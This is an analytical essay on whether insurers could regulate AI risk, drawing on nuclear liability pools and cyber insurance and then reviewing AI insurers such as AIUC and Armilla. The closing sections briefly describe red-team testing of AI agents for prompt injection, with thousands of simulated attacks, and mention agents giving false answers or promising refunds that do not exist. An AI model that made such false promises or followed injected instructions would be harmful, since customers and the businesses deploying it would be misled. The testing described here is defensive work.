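The best evidence comes from John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022). According to Trout, ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates in Gudgel's data with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with INPO's safety index. ANI's surcharges were evidently based at least partly on safety. An insurer that set prices only by customers' size and sector, as many cyber insurers do, would have no reason to produce this pattern.

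But the correlation doesn't show that ANI's engineers discovered anything for themselves. An insurer that only read the NRC's reports and added a surcharge for each bad one would get the same result. ANI's engineers do talk to both organizations. A better test would be whether a high rating factor predicted trouble that the NRC had missed. There have been too few serious accidents for this, so the test would have to use lesser failures, such as emergency shutdowns.

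All the inspectors can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while the NRC, INPO and the insurers were inspecting the plant.

### What the premiums implied about accidents

Proponents of insurance for AI often credit nuclear insurers with a different success, judging the overall danger better than the government did. The insurers never published an accident rate, so economists have inferred one from insurance prices.

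At a 1973 licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, calculated the accident rate implied by insurers' premiums. Wood sets out the calculation. For cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million. About 42% of this went on expenses, which left $580 for claims. An insurer would therefore break even if an accident big enough to use up the cover happened once in about 1,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

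In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The insurers settled the neighbors' claims for $25 million, and by 2003 they had paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. In 1973 they had charged $1,625 per $1 million of cover at the $25 million level, which implies one such accident in about 1,060 reactor-years. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years when the accident happened.

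The government's estimate, from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (known as the Rasmussen Report), was much further off. The study traced the chains of failures that might lead to an accident and added up their probabilities. Its figures implied damage on this scale once in 33,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of such an accident within the first 500 reactor-years would have been 1.5%, compared with about 38% on the insurers' figure. Wood concluded that it would be rash to keep overriding the insurers' view of nuclear risk.

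This supports the insurers only to the extent that the premium reflected expected losses rather than a charge for uncertainty and capital. The manager of the nuclear pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Insurers would presumably have charged that minimum even if they had thought a large accident almost impossible, so Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 may not reflect how likely they thought an accident was.

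The figure of 1 in 1,060 is more reliable because it comes from a price above the minimum. If half of the money left after expenses was a charge for uncertainty, the implied rate would drop to about 1 in 2,100, which is still far closer to the record than 1 in 33,000. The insurers could have privately agreed with the Rasmussen Report only if about 97% of that money was for something other than expected losses. That seems a lot, although insurers of very rare disasters sometimes charge many times what they expect to pay. Wood also acknowledged that the pools had ample opportunity to collude on prices, and that a single accident is weak support for any estimate.

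Trout relies on a later calculation. In their 1981 study for the NRC, Chernick and colleagues wanted to know what it would cost utilities to insure against having to close a reactor early. They estimated the yearly chance of a major accident, P, as

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

where R is the yearly premium, F is the share of losses that comes from major accidents, N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses, and S is what a major accident costs the insurer. A is a correction for interest, refunds and any charge for risk. For liability cover, the average premium was $380,000, F was 99% and N was 30%. With S at $92.5 million and no correction, P comes to 0.0028, or one accident in about 350 reactor-years. The prices of property insurance gave between 1 in 330 and 1 in 570. After the corrections, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. The Rasmussen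 Report's estimate for a core melting was 1 in 20,000.

The 1 in 400 figure, which Trout presents as evidence of the insurers' foresight, comes from premiums they charged in 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident. By then, reactors of the standard American type had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 counting only large ones, with one such accident. An insurer could have arrived at roughly 1 in 400 by dividing that one accident by the reactor-years. Denenberg's calculation is the fairer test because it uses prices from before the accident.

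Chernick and colleagues also assumed that the premium included no separate charge for risk, because companies that can easily absorb a loss shouldn't need much extra pay for taking the risk. If a reactor had been a total loss in 1980, the American insurers would have paid $230 million after reinsurance, which was about 4% of a year's profits for a group of large insurers and under 1% of their net worth. But the researchers admitted that they could not measure the charge, and that if there was one, their estimate of the accident rate was too high. They also warned that the Rasmussen Report might have been counting different events. For example, it may have left out losses like the payment to Three Mile Island's neighbors for lost income.

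The 1992 NRC staff review that Trout cites doesn't support the claim that the insurers had been more accurate. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992) never mentions insurers' estimates. Taylor, the NRC's executive director, reported that the danger from near-misses had fallen sharply between the 1970s and the 1980s. He trusted the direction of the change but warned that the absolute level had "large uncertainties". He attributed much of the drop to the NRC's new rules on equipment, control rooms and training, and some to INPO's evaluations, but said that nobody could measure how much each had contributed.

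Since then, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident like Three Mile Island. At the insurers' rate of 1 in 400, we would expect about ten, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000. Either the plants became much safer after 1979 or the insurers' figure was too high to begin with. Over the whole period, there has been one such accident in somewhat under 5,000 reactor-years, which is about four times the rate in the Rasmussen Report and less than a tenth of the insurers' rate.

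Nuclear liability premiums have hardly changed as a share of the coverage limit, despite four decades without a major accident. In 1981, a single-reactor site paid $380,000 for $160 million of cover, or 0.24% of the limit. In 2025, it paid $1.1 million for $500 million, or 0.22%. The comparison is rough because ANI has refunded part of past premiums when claims stayed low, so operators may pay less than these figures. Even so, the premium looks more like a conventional charge for holding capital than an estimate of danger that insurers keep updating. An AI developer's premium would be a similarly poor guide to its risk.

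### Why operators organized only after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, utilities ran reactors much as they ran coal plants, and they told one another little about what went wrong. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there, whom nobody had warned, misread their instruments in the same way.

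After Three Mile Island, the utilities understood that they were, in the words of Rees's title, "hostages of each other". The public and the NRC treated the accident as the industry's failure, not just one company's. The NRC stopped issuing licenses for new reactors for a time and ordered the owners of reactors like the one that failed to shut them down for changes. A well-run utility could lose a lot of money because of a badly run one in another state, so the good operators now had a reason to inspect the bad ones. The utilities founded INPO within nine months of the accident.

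Devanney gives the insurance rules more of the credit, arguing that the accident made operators realize they were insuring one another under Price-Anderson. This can't be the whole explanation. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, Congress had already created the shared payments before the accident, and the operators had not organized then. Each reactor's share was only $5 million at the time. Three Mile Island didn't trigger the payments either, because the insurers used only about half of the $140 million of private cover available. The operators seem to have feared the public and the government more than the payments.

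Safer operation was also profitable. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Changes that prevent accidents, such as better maintenance and training, also prevent unplanned shutdowns, so a utility that followed INPO's advice could expect to sell more electricity. An AI developer, by contrast, may lose customers to a competitor if it delays a model for further testing.

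### What an AI insurer would have to do without

Writing as an independent researcher in 2024, Trout proposed copying much of this system for AI. Developers alone would be liable, up to a cap, for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure against this liability, and victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would discourage AI development without making anyone more careful. He also argued that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would make them pay something for it in advance.

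Trout expects that under such a law, insurers would have to study how accidents happen and watch their customers closely, because they would have no claims history to rely on. Insurers usually hesitate to pay for safety research because competitors can use the results for free, and they hesitate to make demands because customers can leave. A single pool selling compulsory cover would have neither problem. ANI's example partly supports this, since it has no competitor in liability insurance and sends its engineers into the plants.

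AI shares some of the conditions that helped ANI. There are even fewer frontier developers than reactor operators, so one team could get to know them all. Congress could cap liability and make insurance compulsory, and could add a government backstop or encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. An accident at one developer could also lead to new rules for all of them, which gives them a reason to watch one another, much like the one utilities have.

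The engineering is much harder to copy for AI. Almost all American power reactors belong to two families, both cooled by ordinary water, and most have run for decades, so an engineer who has inspected thirty of them knows what a good one looks like. The engineer can also calculate from physics how hot the fuel can get before it melts and how long the operators have to restore cooling. Nobody can yet give comparable limits for an AI model, and developers replace their best models every few months.

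ANI has also never had to be the main check on a reactor's safety. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom. ANI's surcharges add a little pressure to a system that would mostly work without them. No government agency inspects American AI developers in this way, so an insurer that found something alarming could not report it to a regulator with the same authority.

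Nuclear power and AI also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, while estimates for decontaminating the reactor soon reached about $1 billion. The owner also lost a reactor that had been in commercial operation for only three months. A utility therefore has strong reasons of its own to prevent a meltdown. If thieves copied an AI developer's most capable model and used it to attack hospitals, the hospitals would be harmed, but the developer would still have the model.

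ANI faces some of the same difficulty with new types of reactor, because they have no operating record. WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an insurance broker's interview with one of ANI's engineering directors, covers how insurers examine such projects. ANI's engineers can study the design before construction, and the finished reactor should match it, whereas an AI developer doesn't know exactly what a new model will be able to do until it has trained it.

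## Did cyber insurers make their customers more secure?

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs when hackers break into its computers or its systems fail. These costs include investigators, lawyers, lost business, claims from people whose data the hackers took, and sometimes a ransom. Cyber risk resembles AI risk more than nuclear risk does, because software changes constantly, attackers adapt to each new defense, and insurers started with hardly any record of losses. But unlike nuclear insurers, cyber insurers soon had thousands of claims a year to learn from.

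### What governments and insurers expected

The idea that insurers could make their customers more secure dates back at least to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006). Insurers would set standards for the companies they covered and offer discounts to those that met them. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security called experts to Washington to discuss how to make the market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the government's hope that insurers would learn from claims which defenses had worked, then lower premiums for companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Because policies renew every year, insurers could also update their requirements much faster than a regulator could.

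American cyber premiums grew to about $9.46 billion in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), which covers figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. But insurance still covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Perhaps 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses buy it, and insurers have no leverage over the rest.

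Schwarcz and Wolff say the security benefits never arrived. In their view, cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but does little to strengthen their defenses. They point out that in 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting, the government gave up waiting for insurers to collect the data and passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report incidents.

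### How lawyers kept the findings from insurers

Insurers can learn about security from claims only if they find out how each attack succeeded, and they mostly don't. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks.

After an attack, the victim usually calls a lawyer, often from a list its insurer has approved, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Hiring them through a lawyer gives the findings a better chance of staying out of a later lawsuit. Many lawyers also avoid creating documents. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, since it would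 have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers had become more cautious after courts made companies hand over such reports. One said that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and that no more than 25% still did.

Insurers almost never received written findings from the investigations they paid for. They got a phone call, or slides that they weren't allowed to photograph. One insurer compared the calls to "a game of telephone". Insurers put up with this partly because they would also have to pay if a damaging report helped someone win a lawsuit against their customer. Some also feared that customers would leave a more demanding insurer, and several weren't sure what they would do with the reports. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), which draws on a focus group of 12 insurance professionals in Britain, also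 describes gaps in the data behind underwriting and claims.

The few reports written are a misleading sample. Lawyers were more willing to commission one when the victim had good security and was unlikely to be sued, so the worst failures tended not to be written up.

The study is strong evidence about what these professionals do. The researchers reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, and sent everyone a summary to correct. They did not interview the victims' in-house lawyers and couldn't measure how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. The practice has continued since. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to assume that their communications with investigators won't be privileged, and to give important updates by phone where possible.

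Trout, whose employer AIUC would profit from AI insurance, concedes this point. He thinks only laws requiring disclosure can fix the problem, and he credits breach notification laws with turning insurers' attention back to preventing harm.

### How insurers judged and priced their customers

Cyber insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires to assess customers' security. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even though it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and customers press insurers to keep these checks light, and that an insurer that asks for more may lose the sale.

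They also say that most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earns little or no discount. Their two articles offer no sample of policies to support this. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read policies that insurers had filed with state regulators and found that some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for revenue and industry, and the most sophisticated also took account of security practices. So the claim is roughly right but too sweeping. The filings leave out much of the market, because insurers that specialize in large or unusual risks don't have to file their rates in the same way. By 2024 the insurers that do file wrote only a quarter of American cyber premiums, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025).

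Even a well-informed insurer might not have known which defenses to reward. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. Companies that used automated tools to lock down risky settings on their computers were about six times less likely to have suffered a successful attack. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely, and only if they used it everywhere. These are correlations, and a company that locks down its computers is probably careful in other ways too. Still, this is the kind of analysis that participants in the 2012 meeting had hoped for eleven years earlier.

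### What insurers did change

Insurers could demand security measures even without precise prices. Trout points out that they came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of a break-in). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Governments and security experts were recommending it over the same years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit. But a company that ignores expert advice may act on it if it can't get insurance otherwise.

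Some insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems from outside for problems such as outdated software, and warn customers about what they find. Trout and colleagues call this a positive development. An annual questionnaire is poorly suited to current attacks. Hinton quotes an estimate that the average time hackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours.

Scanning has not guaranteed good results for insurers, though. At-Bay, which sells security monitoring along with its cover, paid out 73% of its premiums in claims and legal defense in 2025, compared with 53% for the whole market. These figures don't show that scanning helps insurers, but they are weak evidence against it, because they cover only one year and At-Bay may have charged less for its cover.

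None of this shows whether insured companies suffer fewer break-ins than similar uninsured companies. Schwarcz and Wolff describe insurers' practices and Trout describes their requirements, but neither measures the effect on break-ins. A good test would track break-ins at similar companies before and after some of their insurers imposed a new requirement.

Market totals can't replace such a test. Claims per policy fell in 2025, because claims rose 20% while policies rose 33%, but most of the new policies were small add-ons to other business insurance, and these add-ons produce few claims. Hinton also reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the most urgent known software flaws, down from 38%. That doesn't suggest that security is improving generally, although the figure includes organizations without insurance.

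### Why a profitable business may not know its customers

Trout's main evidence that insurers understand cyber risk is their loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and the cost of handling them. He puts the usual target at 40% to 60%, which leaves the rest for other expenses and profit. A ratio above 90% suggests the insurer charged too little or was unlucky.

In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout concludes that the insurers had successfully priced in such disasters.

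But those insurers can't have paid for most of the NotPetya losses. Even two years later, American insurers' cyber premiums were only about $2.25 billion. At a loss ratio of 32.4%, that would mean about $730 million in claims from all causes, less than a quarter of what NotPetya alone cost insurers. The rest must have been paid by foreign insurers or under other kinds of policy, especially property insurance. The low ratio in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that cyber insurers had priced in a catastrophe.

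Cyber insurers fared worse when ransomware attacks surged. Their loss ratio rose to about two-thirds in 2020 and stayed there in 2021. They responded by raising prices. In 2021 American insurers' total premiums rose 75% while the number of policies fell 7%, so the average premium rose by almost 90%. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic surely contributed, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the lockdowns.

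The higher prices restored profits within a couple of years. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, at most about a tenth of that year's nearly $15 billion in worldwide cyber premiums, and barely affected prices. The American loss ratio for 2024 was 48.7%.

In 2025 it rose to 53%, yet by early 2026 prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. Insurers seem to be cutting prices to compete for customers, not because the customers have become safer. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that if this continues, the market could face another correction like the one in 2021.

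Even a steady profit wouldn't prove that insurers can tell safe customers from unsafe ones. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Half are careful and cost it an average of $3,000 a year in claims, and half are careless and cost $7,000. If it charges everyone $10,000, it collects $10 million, pays out $5 million and has a loss ratio of 50%. A better-informed insurer might charge the careful customers $6,000 and the careless ones $14,000, and it would have the same revenue and loss ratio. Only the second insurer gives a careless company a reason to improve, because becoming careful would save it $8,000 a year in premiums.

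Telling the two insurers apart requires separate loss ratios for careful and careless customers. With the flat price, these would be 30% for careful customers and 70% for careless ones. With the adjusted prices, both would be 50%. Comparing insurers' overall loss ratios doesn't help much, because a few large claims, or new estimates of what old claims will cost, can outweigh any skill in choosing customers. The insurer Starr had a loss ratio of 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025, and it is very unlikely to have learned enough about security in a year to explain that change.

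### Merck and the war exclusion

The NotPetya software wiped tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, one of its largest victims. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that covered damage from almost any cause. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military, which had aimed the software at Ukraine.

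A New Jersey trial court sided with Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges thought the exclusion referred to military action and didn't cover a cyberattack on a drug company. The insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

Neither the insurers nor their customers had such an attack in mind when they agreed to those policies, and insurers had probably charged little or nothing for the risk. Insurers have since tightened their wording. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting in 2023. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure.

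A frontier developer could face the same argument. If spies stole its most capable model and used it to attack another country's hospitals, the developer's insurers might call the attack an act of war. They could do so even if they had carefully inspected the developer's security. Courts would then have to work out who carried out the attack and on whose orders.

The NAIC counted 28,555 cyber claims that insurers closed without payment in 2024, and 9,941 that they paid. Some of the unpaid losses were presumably smaller than the deductible, and companies often report an incident just in case it becomes expensive, so it doesn't follow that insurers wrongly rejected three-quarters of claims. Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You* predicts that no customer of AI insurance will ever be paid. Judging by the cyber record, that is too pessimistic, but an insured company can't count on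 the money.

### Would AI insurance go the same way?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this history. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and insurers may learn little about new models from old incidents. Judging an AI system's safety is at least as hard as judging a computer network's, and experts agree less about which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond with crude prices, exclusions and legal advice. They would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports.

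*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper system for verifying what customers claim about their defenses. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right, but Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute that cyber insurance grew.

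Trout has two main replies. The first is that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. For example, it might refuse to cover an AI agent that has no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. The second is that even crude prices discourage excessive activity. If the premium rises with the amount of AI a company deploys, the company pays something for the added risk, however carelessly it behaves. Trout also notes that testing an AI system for weaknesses is cheap, whereas nobody can stress-test a live nuclear reactor.

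The first reply is stronger. Multi-factor authentication spread without anyone working out the right discount for it. But it was already a well-understood defense, and an insurer could at least ask whether a company had it. An AI insurer could make similar demands about who may copy a model's weights, but it would find it much harder to write a requirement that the model itself be safe.

The second reply depends on how the insurer measures activity. Cyber insurers use revenue, and by that measure a developer that trains powerful models but sells nothing would look like a very small risk. The insurer would have to base its price on something else, such as how much computing power the developer uses or how many AI agents it runs internally, and it could learn these only from the developer.

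The premium would also have to be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. Trout gives typical cyber premiums as 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million a year. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing wouldn't train a smaller model to save part of that premium.

### A handful of very large customers

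Some of the critics' objections are weaker for frontier developers, because an insurer could inspect every developer in so small a group. Schwarcz and colleagues heard that insurers sometimes ask for the investigators' report on claims worth millions of dollars, but not on smaller claims. In one case, a foreign insurer refused to pay until it had seen the report, and the company handed it over.

Other objections apply more strongly to insuring AI developers. Cyber insurers can survive with crude prices because their mistakes average out over many customers. An insurer with only five customers could lose decades of premiums to one misjudgment, and would never see enough claims to learn which safeguards work. Cyber insurers also pass much of their risk to reinsurers, which weakens their incentive to inspect customers. According to the NAIC, reinsurers received between 50% and 65% of the world's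 cyber premiums in 2022. A policy for a frontier developer would probably need at least as much reinsurance.

Claims from the largest companies also show that an insurer can end up worse off even when its customers make fewer claims. Chubb, an insurer, found that customers with at least $1 billion in revenue made about 10 claims per 100 policies in its latest figures, down from 15. But the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) attributes the larger claims partly to lost business and the rising cost of lawsuits over privacy and stolen data. Similarly, an AI developer could have fewer incidents each year while the worst incident it might cause became much larger.

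Large customers can also resist inspection. At the time of the interviews, one cyber insurer had drafted a clause requiring customers to hand over every investigator's report, but was not yet pushing it. Lawyers at large firms, who don't depend on insurers for work, felt freer to refuse such requests. A frontier developer would have lawyers like these. It could also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already do this.

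## What do the new AI insurers check, and what do they cover?

Most insurance against AI accidents today comes from policies that don't mention AI. Suppose an accountant buys professional liability insurance, which pays when bad work harms a client, and then lets a chatbot do some of the work. The policy probably covers the chatbot's mistakes, because the insurer never thought to exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. Outsiders can't learn anything about the chatbot's safety from it, because the insurer took on the risk without asking about it.

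Trout and colleagues think silent cover accounts for the vast majority of the risk that insurers carry from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London said their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. They infer from this that underwriters are too confident. But the surveys asked different people about different things, and a firm could handle a simple chatbot well without any system for governing agents.

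Underwriters seem to be short of facts. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and admitted that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. According to the September 2026 CSIS report, the association also found that insurers couldn't always tell whether a customer used AI.

### How insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies

The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to add its exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, the basic cover for injuring people or damaging their property. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, under which it could refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. In July 2026, the Insurance Services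 Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. CSIS calls this "regulation by withdrawal." But many insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI without using it yet. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. CSIS expects the big change at the next round of renewals.

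CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that makes the retreat look more complete than it is. The table lists 14 kinds of AI loss against eight common types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Those policies would exclude many of the same losses even if AI were not involved. Patent infringement, for instance, needs a specialist policy in either case.

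*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 ways in which AI could cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken no visible position on 969 of these. Of the other 461, insurers claimed to cover about 53% and excluded 20%, while 28% were silent. The researchers counted a risk as covered whenever an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit. They also deliberately included 14 specialist AI products, so a typical business with ordinary policies would have much less explicit cover.

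Some insurers cap AI coverage instead of excluding it. A company with a $10 million cyber policy might have only $1 million of coverage for AI. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are responding in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, with some clarifying that they cover AI and others removing that coverage.

Exclusions and silent cover don't lead insurers to inspect anyone, so any inspection worth an outsider's attention would have to come from the much smaller group of companies that cover AI on purpose.

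### Who sells AI cover, and who pays the claims

Most of these specialists are managing general agents rather than insurers. They choose customers, set prices and issue policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. Leung and colleagues put AIUC, Armilla and Testudo in this group. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, pays claims with its own money.

The details below come mostly from Leung and colleagues and CSIS. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* also gives AIUC's limit. Testudo's limit is less certain because it comes from Agent Insured EU (2026), an unsigned guide for European buyers.

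| Seller | Who pays the claims | Who is insured | What triggers payment | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Munich Re, which shares some risk through the insurer Mosaic | Companies that guarantee an AI system's performance | The system performs worse than an agreed level | Described only as mid-market |
| Armilla | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through Lloyd's | Businesses that sell or use AI | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | $25 million |
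| AIUC | Insurers it calls "the world's most trusted" | AI vendors and their customers | An agent's failure, such as a false answer or a data leak | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lloyd's insurers, with capacity from Atrium and QBE | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | A legal claim made during the policy period | $9.25 million |

Munich Re's cover has been on sale since 2018 and has the clearest trigger. Suppose a company sells lenders a tool that screens mortgage applications, and promises to compensate them if the tool judges fewer than 95% of applications correctly. Munich Re insures that promise. It could first test the tool on 10,000 past applications. If the tool got 9,600 right, its true accuracy on similar applications would very probably be between 95.6% and 96.4%. The main remaining risk is that future applicants will differ from past ones, a problem called model drift.

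This is probably the soundest AI insurance on the market, because the failures are frequent enough for insurers to count before they set a price. It is a poor template for insuring a frontier developer, because there is no large set of past laboratory escapes on which to test a model.

Armilla sells a similar guarantee, backed by a group of reinsurers, and a separate liability policy, according to GARP (2025). In early 2026 it raised the liability limit to $25 million and extended the cover for autonomous agents (FFNews, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M*, 2026). Agent Insured EU's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* says that Armilla does a technical evaluation of each system before offering cover, and that medical diagnosis and mental health uses aren't eligible. If so, the exclusions are sensible underwriting, but they mean that Armilla doesn't inspect some of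 the products whose mistakes are most likely to kill someone.

More sellers of AI cover appeared during 2026. The London underwriter CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to combine insurance with continuous measurement of what a customer's AI agents are doing (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). In November the cyber insurance agency Cowbell began selling AI agent liability cover as a separate policy for small and midsize firms (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). Harbor's and Cowbell's offerings are too new to have a track record.

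Demand seems strong, at least in surveys. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six large markets. More than 90% said they needed cover tailored to AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But respondents didn't have to commit to buying anything, and a 10% increase on an existing policy might not pay for much inspection.

### What AIUC tests before it sells a policy

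AIUC has the most ambitious scheme of these sellers, with three connected products: a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, a certificate for agents that meet it, and insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). It has since raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), *AIUC $40m*.

The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Many are specific, such as one that requires a company to have outsiders check its agent for false answers at least every three months. Others deal with prompt injection, leaked data, and agents that take actions they shouldn't.

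A company that wants a certificate first works with AIUC to find and fix its gaps, which can mean writing missing policies or changing the software. AIUC then attacks the working agent with thousands of test prompts. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence that the company meets the standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must look at the code, settings and logs of the live system. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

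This is much more thorough than a cyber insurer's questionnaire. A company can't pass just by stating that its agent resists prompt injection, because AIUC tests this itself. The quarterly tests also address one of the main problems with annual policies, that an agent's underlying model may change before the policy ends. But the whole process takes only five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, while METR needed eleven weeks to answer a single question at Anthropic.

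In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent review of the scheme, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, which include preventing catastrophic misuse. He advises buyers to ask what was actually tested in those areas.

### How ElevenLabs got its policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, an $11 billion start-up that makes synthetic voices, became the first company with insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Other businesses use ElevenLabs' platform to build agents that answer customers' calls, and more than three million of these agents are in use. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and that the policy covers what the agents do once ElevenLabs'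 customers deploy them.

If an airline's ElevenLabs agent promised callers a refund that doesn't exist, the airline might honor the promise and ask ElevenLabs to cover the cost. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists leaked data and financial loss from false answers as the two main things the policy covers. Losses from a false answer can be tiny. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over one from its chatbot. A claim would be serious only if the same mistake reached thousands of callers or their data leaked.

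The 5,000 simulations help estimate how often such mistakes happen, but they can miss rare ones. Even if the agent had passed every test and the tests closely resembled real attacks, it could still fail up to about 0.06% of the time, because an agent with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 5,000. If each of the three million agents faced one such attack a year, that would allow up to 1,800 failures. An insurer can cover 1,800 mistaken refunds, but if one failure could cost $1 billion, far more testing would be needed.

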